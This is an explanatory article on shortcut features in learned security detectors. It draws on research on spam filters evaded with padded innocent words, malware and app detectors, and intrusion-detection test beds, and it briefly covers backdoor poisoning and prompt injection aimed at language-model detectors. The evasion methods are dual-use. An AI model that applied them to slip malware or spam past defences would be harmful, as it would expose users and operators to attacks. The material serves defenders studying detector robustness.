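# Shortcut features in machine-learned security detectors and how adversaries exploited them

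## How a learned detector works and what a shortcut feature is

In computer security, a detector is a program that labels an input (an email, a file, a web page, a stretch of network traffic) as malicious or benign. In a learned detector, the labeling rule comes from examples. Engineers collect many labeled inputs, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. Spam filters, antivirus products, intrusion detection systems and phishing blockers all contain learned detectors, and language models now do some of the same work.

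A training algorithm is given labeled examples rather than a definition of an attack, and it uses any property of the inputs that helps to reproduce the labels. Some of these properties are part of the attack itself, while others, called shortcut features, only happened to accompany the attacks in the training data. An attacker who discovers that a detector relies on a shortcut feature can change that feature without changing the attack. Researchers and attackers have been doing this for about two decades, beginning with spam.

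### Scores and thresholds

A feature is a measurable property of the input, written as a number: 1 if a file contains a certain string and 0 if it does not, say, or the count of links in a message. The simplest learned detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and compares the sum with a threshold *t*:

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, with an alarm if score > t

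A positive weight pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative weight towards "benign". Training means choosing the constant and the weights so that malicious examples score high and benign ones low. Deep neural networks differ mostly in that they compute their own features instead of taking an engineer's list. Their last step is usually the same weighted sum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers in general this way, and treats the outputs of a deep network's next-to-last layer as its features.

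Whoever chooses the threshold has to trade one kind of error for another. A higher threshold lets more malicious inputs through (false negatives), and a lower one flags more benign inputs (false positives). Reducing both requires better features or better weights.

Operators of security detectors usually have reason to set a high threshold, because benign inputs vastly outnumber attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that catches 99% of malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. With a hundred benign inputs for every malicious one, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. An operator who cannot review that many alarms raises the threshold and accepts more misses. This makes evasion easier, because a malicious file only has to look benign enough to score below the raised threshold.

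### A small example

This example uses an invented detector for programs, with a constant of −1.0, a threshold of 1.0 and three features. The malicious program is ransomware, which encrypts the victim's documents and demands payment for the key.

| | Weight | Ransomware | Ransomware plus licence text | Backup program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts documents in the user's folders | +3.0 | yes | yes | yes |
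| Starts itself with the computer | +1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contains the text of a common software licence | −3.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Score | | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Verdict | | alarm | pass | pass |

The training data justify the weight on the licence text. Suppose 40% of the benign programs in the data contained such a text and only 2% of the malicious ones did. One simple learning rule sets a feature's weight to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in malicious programs to its frequency in benign ones, which here is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. If encryption occurred in 40% of the malicious programs and 2% of the benign ones, the same rule would give it a weight of about +3.0. In the training data, the two features are equally good evidence, in opposite directions.

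The two features are not equally good evidence once an attacker is involved. An attacker can easily paste a licence into a file without changing what the program does, yet this cancels the encryption code's whole contribution to the score. This is possible because the detector simply adds up the evidence, so enough evidence that a file is harmless can offset any amount of evidence that it is malicious.

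Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would catch the altered ransomware, but it would also flag the backup program and any small in-house tool that starts with the computer and carries no licence (−1.0 + 1.0 = 0.0). The altered ransomware and the backup program have identical features, so no choice of threshold or weights can separate them. The licence text had prevented false alarms on backup programs, so deleting it from the feature list brings those alarms back unless the engineers find a property that really differs between ransomware and backup software, such as who holds the key.

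### Two tests, and the price of a change

A shortcut feature is a feature that predicts the label in the training data although the malicious function does not depend on it.

Anyone with the data can check statistically whether a feature predicts the label. In Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the label y is +1 or −1, the feature f is scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and the feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least some positive number ρ. But nobody can tell from training data alone, however much they have, whether the malicious function depends on the feature. Someone has to change the feature and see if the attack still works. If the attack breaks, the feature is a conserved feature, as encryption is for ransomware. Later work on malicious documents tried to find such features by experiment.

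The definition deliberately leaves out how much money or effort the change takes, because this varies greatly among features that are shortcuts by any reasonable standard. Arp and colleagues describe an intrusion detector whose training attacks came largely from one region of the network, so it may learn to flag a range of addresses instead of a pattern of attack. The same attack would work from other addresses, but the attacker would have to rent or break into other machines to use them, whereas a licence text is free.

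Domain age is a harder case. Suppose the phishing pages in a training set are mostly on domains a few weeks old, and the benign pages on domains that are years old. Age then predicts the label, but it is a shortcut because a fake login page steals passwords just as well from an old domain as from a new one. It is also hard for attackers to change, since they have to wait, buy an aged domain, or break into someone else's site. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation may be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for, and they recommend fixing the objective in advance. Domain age is a sensible feature if the aim is to make phishing campaigns harder to run. But if the detector is meant to recognise phishing pages on any site, relying on age will tend to make it miss those on hijacked sites.

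Packing is harder still to classify. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself in memory when it runs. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) note in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that malware uses packing to evade analysis, but benign programs also use it to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. In a training set where most malware is packed and most benign software is not, packing predicts the label. Whether it is a shortcut depends on how we define the malicious function. If the function includes hiding from analysts, packing contributes to it. The cleaner definition covers only what the program does to its victim, which makes packing a shortcut and hiding a benefit the attacker loses by giving it up. An attacker who stops packing removes one feature that detectors use, but exposes the code to every detector that reads files without running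 them.

### Where the idea comes from

The main definition of the term comes from outside security. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing because it had learned position rather than shape.

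Ordinary testing could not have exposed this, because rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all do well when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues collect real cases of the same kind. Image classifiers recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. One pneumonia classifier had learned to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, for instance from a metal token in the image, and did reasonably well by combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

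For detectors, it makes sense to define a shortcut as a predictive feature that the attack does not depend on, rather than one that fails on different data. In security, the different data that matter are those the attacker can produce, which include anything that still works as an attack.

Ilyas and colleagues had come at a similar idea a year earlier from the study of adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier err. The common view treated these as aberrations. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the tiny changes were altering features that really do predict the label, and they tested this in a rather clever way:

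1. They took training images and changed each one imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to some other class.
2. They relabelled each image with that other class, so that to a human eye the new training set was simply wrong: a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
3. They trained a fresh classifier on the wrong-looking set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy when the researchers had picked the other class at random. It reached 43.7% when they had picked it by a fixed rule, which made the visible content misleading. Normal training gave 95.3%. If the changes had been meaningless noise, the new classifier should have done no better than guessing, which would give 10%, so the imperceptible patterns carry information about the class. Standard training does not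 distinguish these patterns from the features people use, because it rewards only accurate prediction.

The formal part of this work applies well to detectors. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature robust if it stays correlated with the label, on average, even after an adversary makes the worst change from a permitted set. For images, that set contains only tiny changes. For a detector, it can contain every change, however large, that leaves the malicious function intact. A useful feature that is not robust to these changes is very close to a shortcut feature as defined above. How many of these changes an attacker can make in practice depends on the resources they require.

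*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses "spurious correlation" for a link in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on that link in its decisions. It also sorts the correlations by origin. Some are world-induced, such as the link between waterbirds and water, since waterbirds do mostly appear in front of it. Others are sampling-induced, arising from how the data was gathered, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures. Defenders can remove sampling-induced correlations by collecting data more carefully, but this does not remove world-induced ones, which would include the link between young domains and phishing if phishing domains really are mostly young.

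The same survey gives reasons why models take shortcuts even when better features are available. Simple features are easier to learn, and models rely on a spurious feature when the relevant ones are noisier. The second reason should matter more in security than in recognizing birds, because attackers try to hide the relevant features, and a trace that nobody bothered to hide may be the cleanest signal in the data.

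### Drift, poisoning, perturbation and injection

Several other failures can look like shortcuts. One is drift, the change of inputs over time as new software, new kinds of attack and new habits of writing mail appear. Drift can degrade a detector even if all the features it relies on are relevant and no adversary has studied it. A shortcut may also work for years and then fail when the correlation behind it disappears, which looks like drift to the operator.

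The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, while in evasion the attacker changes inputs to a trained model. Exploiting a shortcut the model already has is evasion, but an attacker can also use poisoning to create a shortcut. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, with a chosen label, and the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. Steinmann and colleagues treat the trigger as a deliberately introduced spurious correlation.

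The distinction between shortcuts and tiny adversarial perturbations is less clear. Some perturbations exploit predictive but brittle features, as in the experiment with the wrong-looking labels, and those features are similar to shortcuts. Others exploit a weakness in one particular set of model weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. The requirement that perturbations be small comes from work on images, where a person might look at the result. Nobody inspects a program's unused bytes by eye, so an attacker targeting a file detector can add a megabyte of them.

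Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in the material being examined, intending the model to take it as an instruction. It applies only to detectors built on language models. When it works, it does so because the model follows instructions, whereas a shortcut works because the model associates a property with a label. A single passage in a suspicious file could have both effects. A fair way to separate them is to remove the instruction, keep the rest of the wording, and see whether the remaining text still changes the verdict.

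### Shortcuts in published detectors

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that leading security conferences had published over ten years, on subjects from malware and network intrusion to online scams. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. Six of the papers (20%) had spurious correlations, which detectors can learn as shortcuts. The true number is probably higher, because the reviewers chose the milder category in doubtful cases and often could not tell when a paper made no attempt to explain its model's decisions. Sampling bias, a common source of such correlations, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. The papers were hand-picked, not randomly sampled, so the percentages describe prominent research and should not be generalized to commercial products.

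The same researchers then demonstrated the problem on Android malware. Studies often use apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of its apps come from the Google Play store, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners come from Chinese app stores. Anyone who builds a training set without noticing this will get benign apps mostly from one store and malicious apps mostly from others.

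Arp and colleagues built that flawed data set deliberately, with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores. For comparison, they built a second set with the same benign apps and 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. They trained a linear classifier, a weighted sum as described above, on each set, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

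| | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin: accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Drebin: share of malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs: accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Opseqs: share of malware caught | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Accuracy hardly changes, because ten in eleven apps are benign and the classifier still gets those right. But the share of malware it misses rises sharply, for Drebin from 36 to 154 in every thousand malicious apps. The address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards "benign", so the classifier seems to have partly learned which store an app came from.

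"Partly" and "it seems" are needed here because nobody removed the address and measured its contribution. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to spot, which would account for some of the drop. The 2022 paper took the address as "indicating" that the classifier had learned origin. The shorter 2024 version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, uses "suggesting", which is the better word.

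In a different experiment, Arp and colleagues did remove the shortcut. They studied programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code, which are not attack detectors but learn in the same way. The training data came from a programming contest whose entrants pasted personal templates into every solution, mostly without using them. When the group removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. The original models had therefore relied on the templates even though the data contained other features that worked nearly as well.

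They found a similar problem in VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. The tokens that most influenced its predictions included brackets, commas and placeholders that often stood for buffer sizes. Certain sizes occurred almost only in safe code. Of 116 snippets with a buffer of size 32, 115 were labelled "not vulnerable". At the same false-alarm rate, a linear model that used only short runs of tokens and had one eighteenth as many parameters caught 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. Arp and colleagues, in *Taking the Red Pill* (2023), trace such artefacts to how people gather data, which can over-represent particular software versions, authors or programming languages.

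### When someone goes looking

In most applications, a model that relies on a shortcut loses some accuracy, but nobody chooses its inputs to exploit the shortcut. The cow classifier misclassifies cows on beaches, and the damage depends on how often it encounters them. The pneumonia model does badly at a new hospital, which is a serious matter, but the hospital did not choose its X-ray tokens to defeat the model.

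Attackers choose the inputs they give a detector. In the invented example, 2% of the malicious training files carried the licence text. On test files from the same source, the feature can therefore account for at most two missed attacks in a hundred, which any engineer would accept in return for the false alarms it prevents. Once an attacker learns of the feature, every new ransomware file can carry the text, and every file that scores like the one in the table gets through. The detector's weights are the same, but the attacker now decides how often malicious files carry the text.

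Finding a shortcut feature takes some work, but an attacker may not need to know how the model was trained or designed. NIST notes that an attacker without this knowledge may still have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the labels or scores that come back. A shortcut found in one detector may also work against another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained models tend to pick up similar brittle features when their data come from the same distribution. In their image experiments, the types of network that learned best from the data that looked mislabeled were also fooled most often by another model's adversarial examples. Detectors trained on the same public malware collections could plausibly share brittle features too.

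The defender may not notice for some time. The test files date from before anyone had a reason to add a licence, so the detector's score on them does not change.

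## Spam filters and the words of ordinary mail

A spammer can exploit a mail filter much as the ransomware author in the invented example exploited the malware detector, by leaving the sales pitch unchanged and adding words that the filter associates with ordinary mail. This has almost no downside for the spammer, since the recipient does not have to read or even see the added words.

### How a word gets its weight

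Many of the filters that spread in the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. The program starts with a collection of spam and a collection of legitimate mail, and counts how many messages in each contain a given word. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a new message is spam are the odds before anyone looks at it, multiplied by how much likelier its words are in spam than in legitimate mail. Nobody can count how often a whole message's worth of words occurs together, because almost every message is unique. The method therefore assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class, which is the "naive" part, and multiplies the ratios for the single words. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

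log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

This filter uses the same weighted sum and the same rule for setting weights as the invented ransomware example, so words more common in legitimate mail than in spam get negative weights.

The programmer Paul Graham did much to popularize such filters with *A Plan for Spam* (2002). His own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. It learned signs of spam that he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red. It also learned signs of legitimate mail, such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently", which were rare in spam, and "describe", which appeared in none of his 4,000 spam examples. Such words allow a friend's message to mention sex without being marked as spam. To reduce false positives further, he counted every occurrence in legitimate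 mail twice, which made these words slightly stronger evidence that a message was legitimate.

Graham's later essay *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) gives figures for the word "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate messages. Those frequencies are 0.2 and 0.006, so the word's weight is about +3.5. A word with the reverse frequencies would have a weight of about −3.5 and would cancel "cash" exactly.

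Innocent words fit the definition of a shortcut feature well, because their absence predicts spam but a spam can contain them and still work. Graham's filter once passed a spam that happened to contain "perl", "python" and "tcl", programming languages he wrote about, and "morris", the name of a friend. To do this on purpose, a spammer would have to know which words to use.

### Could a spammer guess the words?

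Graham argued that spammers could not know which words would get their mail past his filter. The filter used only the fifteen words with the most extreme spam probabilities, so padding a message with neutral words like "onion" would achieve nothing. The spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail. These are the names of friends and family and the vocabulary of the recipient's work. They differ from person to person, and the spammer has "no way of figuring out what they are". The spammer could only use fewer incriminating words, which is hard to do in an advertisement for mortgages.

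The argument holds only if each person's filter is trained on their own mail. Yet in the same essay Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers on filters built from everybody's mail, because he worried that the few people who answer spam, and so keep it profitable, would never train a filter themselves. He expected individual training to take over from this shared starting point. But customers who share a filter also share its innocent words, so a list of those words that gets spam past the filter for one customer does so for all of them.

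John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a personal filter called POPFile, tested the argument and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. His later account, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), reports that adding random words to a short spam got only 0.04% of the modified messages delivered. He then gave the attacker feedback by putting web bugs in the messages. These are remote images that contact the sender's server when a mail program displays them, so the sender could tell which messages had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam through. Blocking remote images removes this source of feedback.

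People on the mailing list of SpamBayes, another personal filter, wondered why words such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott" counted as innocent. One contributor guessed that Graham-Cumming had once been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Montanaro (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, pointed out that Graham-Cumming could have taken words from his own web pages and public posts instead of using 10,000 messages. Another message in the same thread reported real spam that quoted the recipient's own posts, "but very rarely", since it costs far more per recipient than sending one message to millions.

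So Graham was wrong that spammers had no way to find personal words, but mostly right that finding them would not be worth the effort. However, Wittel and Wu noted in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that the approach in Graham-Cumming's experiment, though impractical against one user, might be worthwhile against a large group that shares a single filter configuration.

### Common words and one short spam

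Wittel and Wu also repeated the simple attack of adding words to spam, using common English words as well as random dictionary words. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then made 1,000 variants of one short advertisement for a spyware remover for each number of added words.

CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", did much worse:

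| Common words added | Labelled spam | Labelled unsure | Labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming summarised this by saying that 50 words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only if a verdict of "unsure" counts as getting past. Random dictionary words also worked, but the attack needed about four times as many. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped a little, but 735 variants with 100 common words still passed as legitimate.

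These results conflict with the 0.04% that Graham-Cumming found for random words, and the test mail may explain the difference. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the messages had only minimal headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, and spammers have more trouble making those look innocent. The training data also took spam from one public archive and legitimate mail from another, so any difference between the archives could have looked like a difference between spam and legitimate mail. Arp and colleagues later created the same flaw on purpose with app stores. The experiment also used only one base message, so it provides little evidence about spam in general, as Wittel and Wu acknowledged in calling for larger tests.

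CRM114 may have been immune because it scores sequences of words as well as single words, and common words in random order do not form the phrases of ordinary mail. But the experimenters also trained it differently, only on its own mistakes, and they did not separate the effects of the two differences.

### A filter trained on Hotmail

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) reported a much larger test. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that month. Few users had labelled enough mail to train a personal filter, so the filters were shared, a case that Graham's argument did not cover.

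Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which in this setting is equivalent to logistic regression. Both use weighted sums, but naive Bayes sets each word's weight from that word's frequencies alone, whereas maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to best predict the labels. For a fair comparison, they set both thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, but users mislabel messages and disagree about what spam is, so some of the messages counted as errors were flagged correctly. In a brief test at 5%, both filters were easier to fool, as expected with a higher threshold.

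At 10%, maximum entropy missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes. By the usual standard it was clearly the better filter.

Lowd and Meek measured fragility by rescaling the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. Spammers had already padded so many messages with random words that unusual words had become suspicious. Random dictionary words therefore had positive weights on average, and adding them made mail look more like spam. The most frequent words of ordinary English did help, but with most word lists, getting half of the blocked spam through would have taken more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses were words that occurred far more often in public English texts than in a public archive of spam.

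The next table shows how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through. The first row is the best result without feedback. In the other two rows, the attacker could send test messages and see the verdicts, and the number of test messages is in brackets.

| | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 149 |
| Some feedback | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
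| Extensive feedback | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to evade once the attacker could see its verdicts. Nine words were enough to get spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. The difference comes from how the two methods distribute weight. The average innocent word was worth about the same in both filters, but the strongest had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and only −0.13 in naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter's strongest word alone supplied nearly two thirds of what the median spam needed to pass.

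An attacker who can only guess is unlikely to hit the few very heavily weighted words, and against such an attacker the maximum entropy filter was somewhat harder to beat than naive Bayes. The best source of guesses also differed between the two filters. An attacker using words from news articles needed 112 of them to beat naive Bayes but would have needed 735 against maximum entropy. A spammer who did not know which filter was in use could easily choose a poor source of words.

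Lowd and Meek tried to make maximum entropy more robust by penalising large weights more strongly during training. Attackers then needed 60% to 100% more words to get spam past the filter, but naive Bayes was still more robust. An even stronger penalty might have helped more, but with lower accuracy on unaltered mail. Testing on ordinary mail does not reveal this weakness, because few ordinary spams contain the words with large weights.

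A large shared filter is again the more attractive target, because getting past it may let an attacker deliver enough spam to justify tens of thousands of test messages. Lowd and Meek estimate that 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects 1,000 accounts.

### What spammers were seen doing

The spam that reached people's mailboxes was cruder than the researchers' lists of 9 or 29 words. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) describes spam padded with random dictionary words or with passages from books and news agency reports. Graham had been seeing mail designed to fool Bayesian filters for only a couple of months, and his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. The borrowed passages did not look like spam, but they did not look much like his own mail either, so they hardly affected the score.

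By the end of 2003, spammers were adding text from books to their messages often enough to make the technology news. In a comment on Techdirt's *Spammers Adding Text From Books To Avoid Filters* (2003), one reader said that checking the spam folder had become entertaining and that they had most recently learned something there about the nineteenth-century British economy.

Padding did work against some users' filters. In *More "spam of the future" lately?*, a thread on the SpamBayes list from December 2003, a user complained that messages of nonsensical English with a link were all getting past a trained filter with scores of 10% or less. One respondent doubted that the words were responsible, since random words are innocent only by accident, and concluded that something else in the messages had to explain the scores. A month earlier, the list had discussed a spam with hidden random words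 and a web bug. Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, noted that web addresses and headers usually allowed filters to catch such mail despite the added words, though apparently not in this case.

The largest count comes from the security company Sophos, which collected 28 million spams between July 2003 and April 2004 at addresses set up to attract them. Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed them in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*. He called text in the background colour, which spammers used to insert hidden "good" words, a "spammer favourite". About 80% of the spam contained some form of trickery or obfuscation, but the share without any was rising, and he thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their mail easier to spot. The data do not show how much of the spam reached anyone.

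Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, still count added good words among the techniques that spammers used most, but give no figures. None of these accounts documents a spammer running a systematic search like the one Lowd and Meek simulated. Spammers did use web bugs, which could have provided the feedback for such a search, but Malayter explains them as a way to find out which addresses were live.

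### Retraining, and who is faster

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often on mail that included the attacks. Once spammers overuse a word typical of legitimate mail, the retrained filter stops giving it negative weight.

They tested this by adding up to 100 words to each spam, drawn from lists of 1,000 that the simulated attacker had found through feedback. Naive Bayes blocked 62.5% less spam than before when the words came from the search that needed fewer queries, and 87.2% less with the best words. For maximum entropy, the falls were 99.8% and 99.9%. They then retrained both filters on 5,000 further messages in which the spam carried such words, and duplicated these messages to give them extra weight. In three of the four cases, the retrained filters blocked slightly more of the spam with added words than the original filters had blocked of normal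 spam. In the fourth, they blocked 0.15% less.

This recovery is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data. More importantly, they tested the retrained filters on words from the lists the filters had just learned, whereas a real spammer would look for new ones. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the search for new words.

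Retraining is probably often an adequate defense against padded spam. Each wave provides new training examples once users report it, and a large provider sees many copies of the same wave. The attacker's search for effective words takes thousands of messages and fails if the attacker can't learn how the filter classified them. But the defender has to update the filter often, because a single good word list can get a great deal of spam through between updates. In 2004, Graham-Cumming told buyers of spam filters to expect updates at least daily.

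Retraining a filter only on recent mail can make it vulnerable to old attacks again. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains 20 points for each spam that passes and loses one point for each added word. The two sides took turns, and the researchers trained a new filter on each round's mail. The filter learned to treat words the spammer had used heavily as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. Because those words were then absent from the next round's spam, the new filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer started using them again. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Lowd and Meek had kept the 500,000 old messages in the training data, which should dampen such swings, but a filter trained this way needs more examples of a new attack before it adapts.

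Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the attack. It rests on the observation that a spammer who pays for every word will make the cheapest change that works. For each incoming message x′, the program finds the spams x that such a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after tampering) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would change into x′

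The new filter treats a message as suspicious if a few very innocent words make it look only just legitimate. On a collection with 481 spams, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 before tampering and all 481 after the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 of the tampered spams and flagged none of the 2,412 legitimate messages. However, the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the new filter's design assumed, knew everything about the original filter and was unaware of the new one. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic, and a spammer who added even a few more words than necessary would violate them.

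Retraining also lets outsiders influence the filter. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reversed the good-word attack by sending SpamBayes messages full of ordinary vocabulary, so that it would learn to treat those words as signs of spam. This attack, called poisoning, aims to make the filter block legitimate mail until the user switches it off. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack messages had up to 90,000 words each, so the attacker's share of the text was far above 1%. Testing each message's effect on a small trial filter before training on it detected all of these attacks without rejecting any ordinary spam. But it failed against messages aimed at one particular future email, whose effect does not show up on existing mail.

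### Evidence that cannot be outvoted

Retraining changes the weights, but the filter still adds them up, so enough innocent words can offset any sales pitch. Adding strings to program files or features to web pages exploits the same weakness. Jorgensen and colleagues addressed it by splitting each message into parts, scoring the parts separately and calling the message spam if any part looked like spam. Innocent text in one part then cannot offset the pitch in another. In their experiments, this method was more robust to added words than filters that score the whole message. The simplest version, which cuts the message in half, works only if spammers put their padding at the beginning or the end.

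Another approach relies on something the spammer cannot leave out. Graham noted that nearly every spam needs some way for the recipient to respond, and that about 95% of those he received contained a web address. He advised filter writers to concentrate on the link and, where necessary, examine the site behind it. Some route back to the seller is a conserved feature of most spam, although spammers can change the particular address. Registering a new one costs more than pasting in a page of a novel.

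Padding is also no longer the only easy option. In 2003 Graham thought that rewriting a spam in less incriminating language was the one trick likely to succeed, but that software could not do it for the spammer: "It would take AI to do that." Language models now do it easily. The experiments above all used filters from before 2009, so they don't show how well inserted text still works against the large mail providers of 2025 and 2026. The closest thing to a measurement of rewriting comes from Dalvi and colleagues, who tested a variant of the game in which the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding any. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 of the 481 spams. The filter that anticipated the attack still missed 164, compared with 93 when the spammer could only add words.

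## Intrusion detectors that learned their test data

Intrusion detectors have far fewer real examples to learn from than spam filters do, because everyone receives spam and can recognise it. Researchers have therefore mostly staged the attacks themselves, and staged attacks differ from the traffic around them in ways that have nothing to do with attacking. Many detectors earned excellent scores by learning those differences.

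### What the detector sees

A network intrusion detector monitors the traffic at some point in a network. This traffic is made up of packets. Each packet has a header, which holds the sender's and recipient's addresses and other technical fields, and most also have a payload, the content itself. Some detectors read individual packets, while others read connection records, also called flows, which summarise an exchange between two machines by its duration, the number of packets sent each way, and their size and spacing.

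Some of these detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic. Others are anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal traffic and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Both kinds need labelled attacks for testing, and real ones are hard to get. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) explains that public collections of real traffic leave out payloads because they can contain private mail and passwords. Labelling real traffic also takes an expert who knows the protocols. Researchers can avoid both problems with a test bed, a closed network of machines that simulate users and attackers, because its traffic contains no private data and they know which machine attacked and when.

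### One byte of the header

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built the best-known early intrusion-detection test bed for DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes background traffic modelled on a government site with hundreds of users, and more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. The best four caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to catch, with no more than ten false alarms a day.

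Mahoney and Chan noticed that one of their anomaly detectors was catching many of the attacks in the DARPA data by their time-to-live, a counter in the packet header. The sender's operating system sets the counter to a standard value, and each router on the way subtracts one so that lost packets eventually expire. The hostile packets had a value one lower than the background traffic. They attribute this to the test bed, which generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines even when both used the same address.

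To test how well a detector could perform by relying on such accidents, they wrote one that "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each packet that opens an incoming connection, records the values that occur in training, and raises an alarm at any new value. They tested it on 177 attacks, then repeated the test after mixing in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server.

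| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Time-to-live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The best version caught 45% of the attacks, which would have put it among the leading systems of 1999. It caught them by flagging unfamiliar source addresses, even in attacks on public web and mail servers, which regularly receive connections from new addresses. With real traffic mixed in, the source address still revealed only one attack, a flood that forges its sender addresses from unassigned ranges, which makes an odd address real evidence of the attack.

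The simulated background traffic was too uniform. It contained 29 distinct outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic, and 9 time-to-live values, compared with 177. Every simulated mail session opened with the customary greeting except in two of the attacks, which would have worked just as well with it, so the missing greeting was a shortcut feature.

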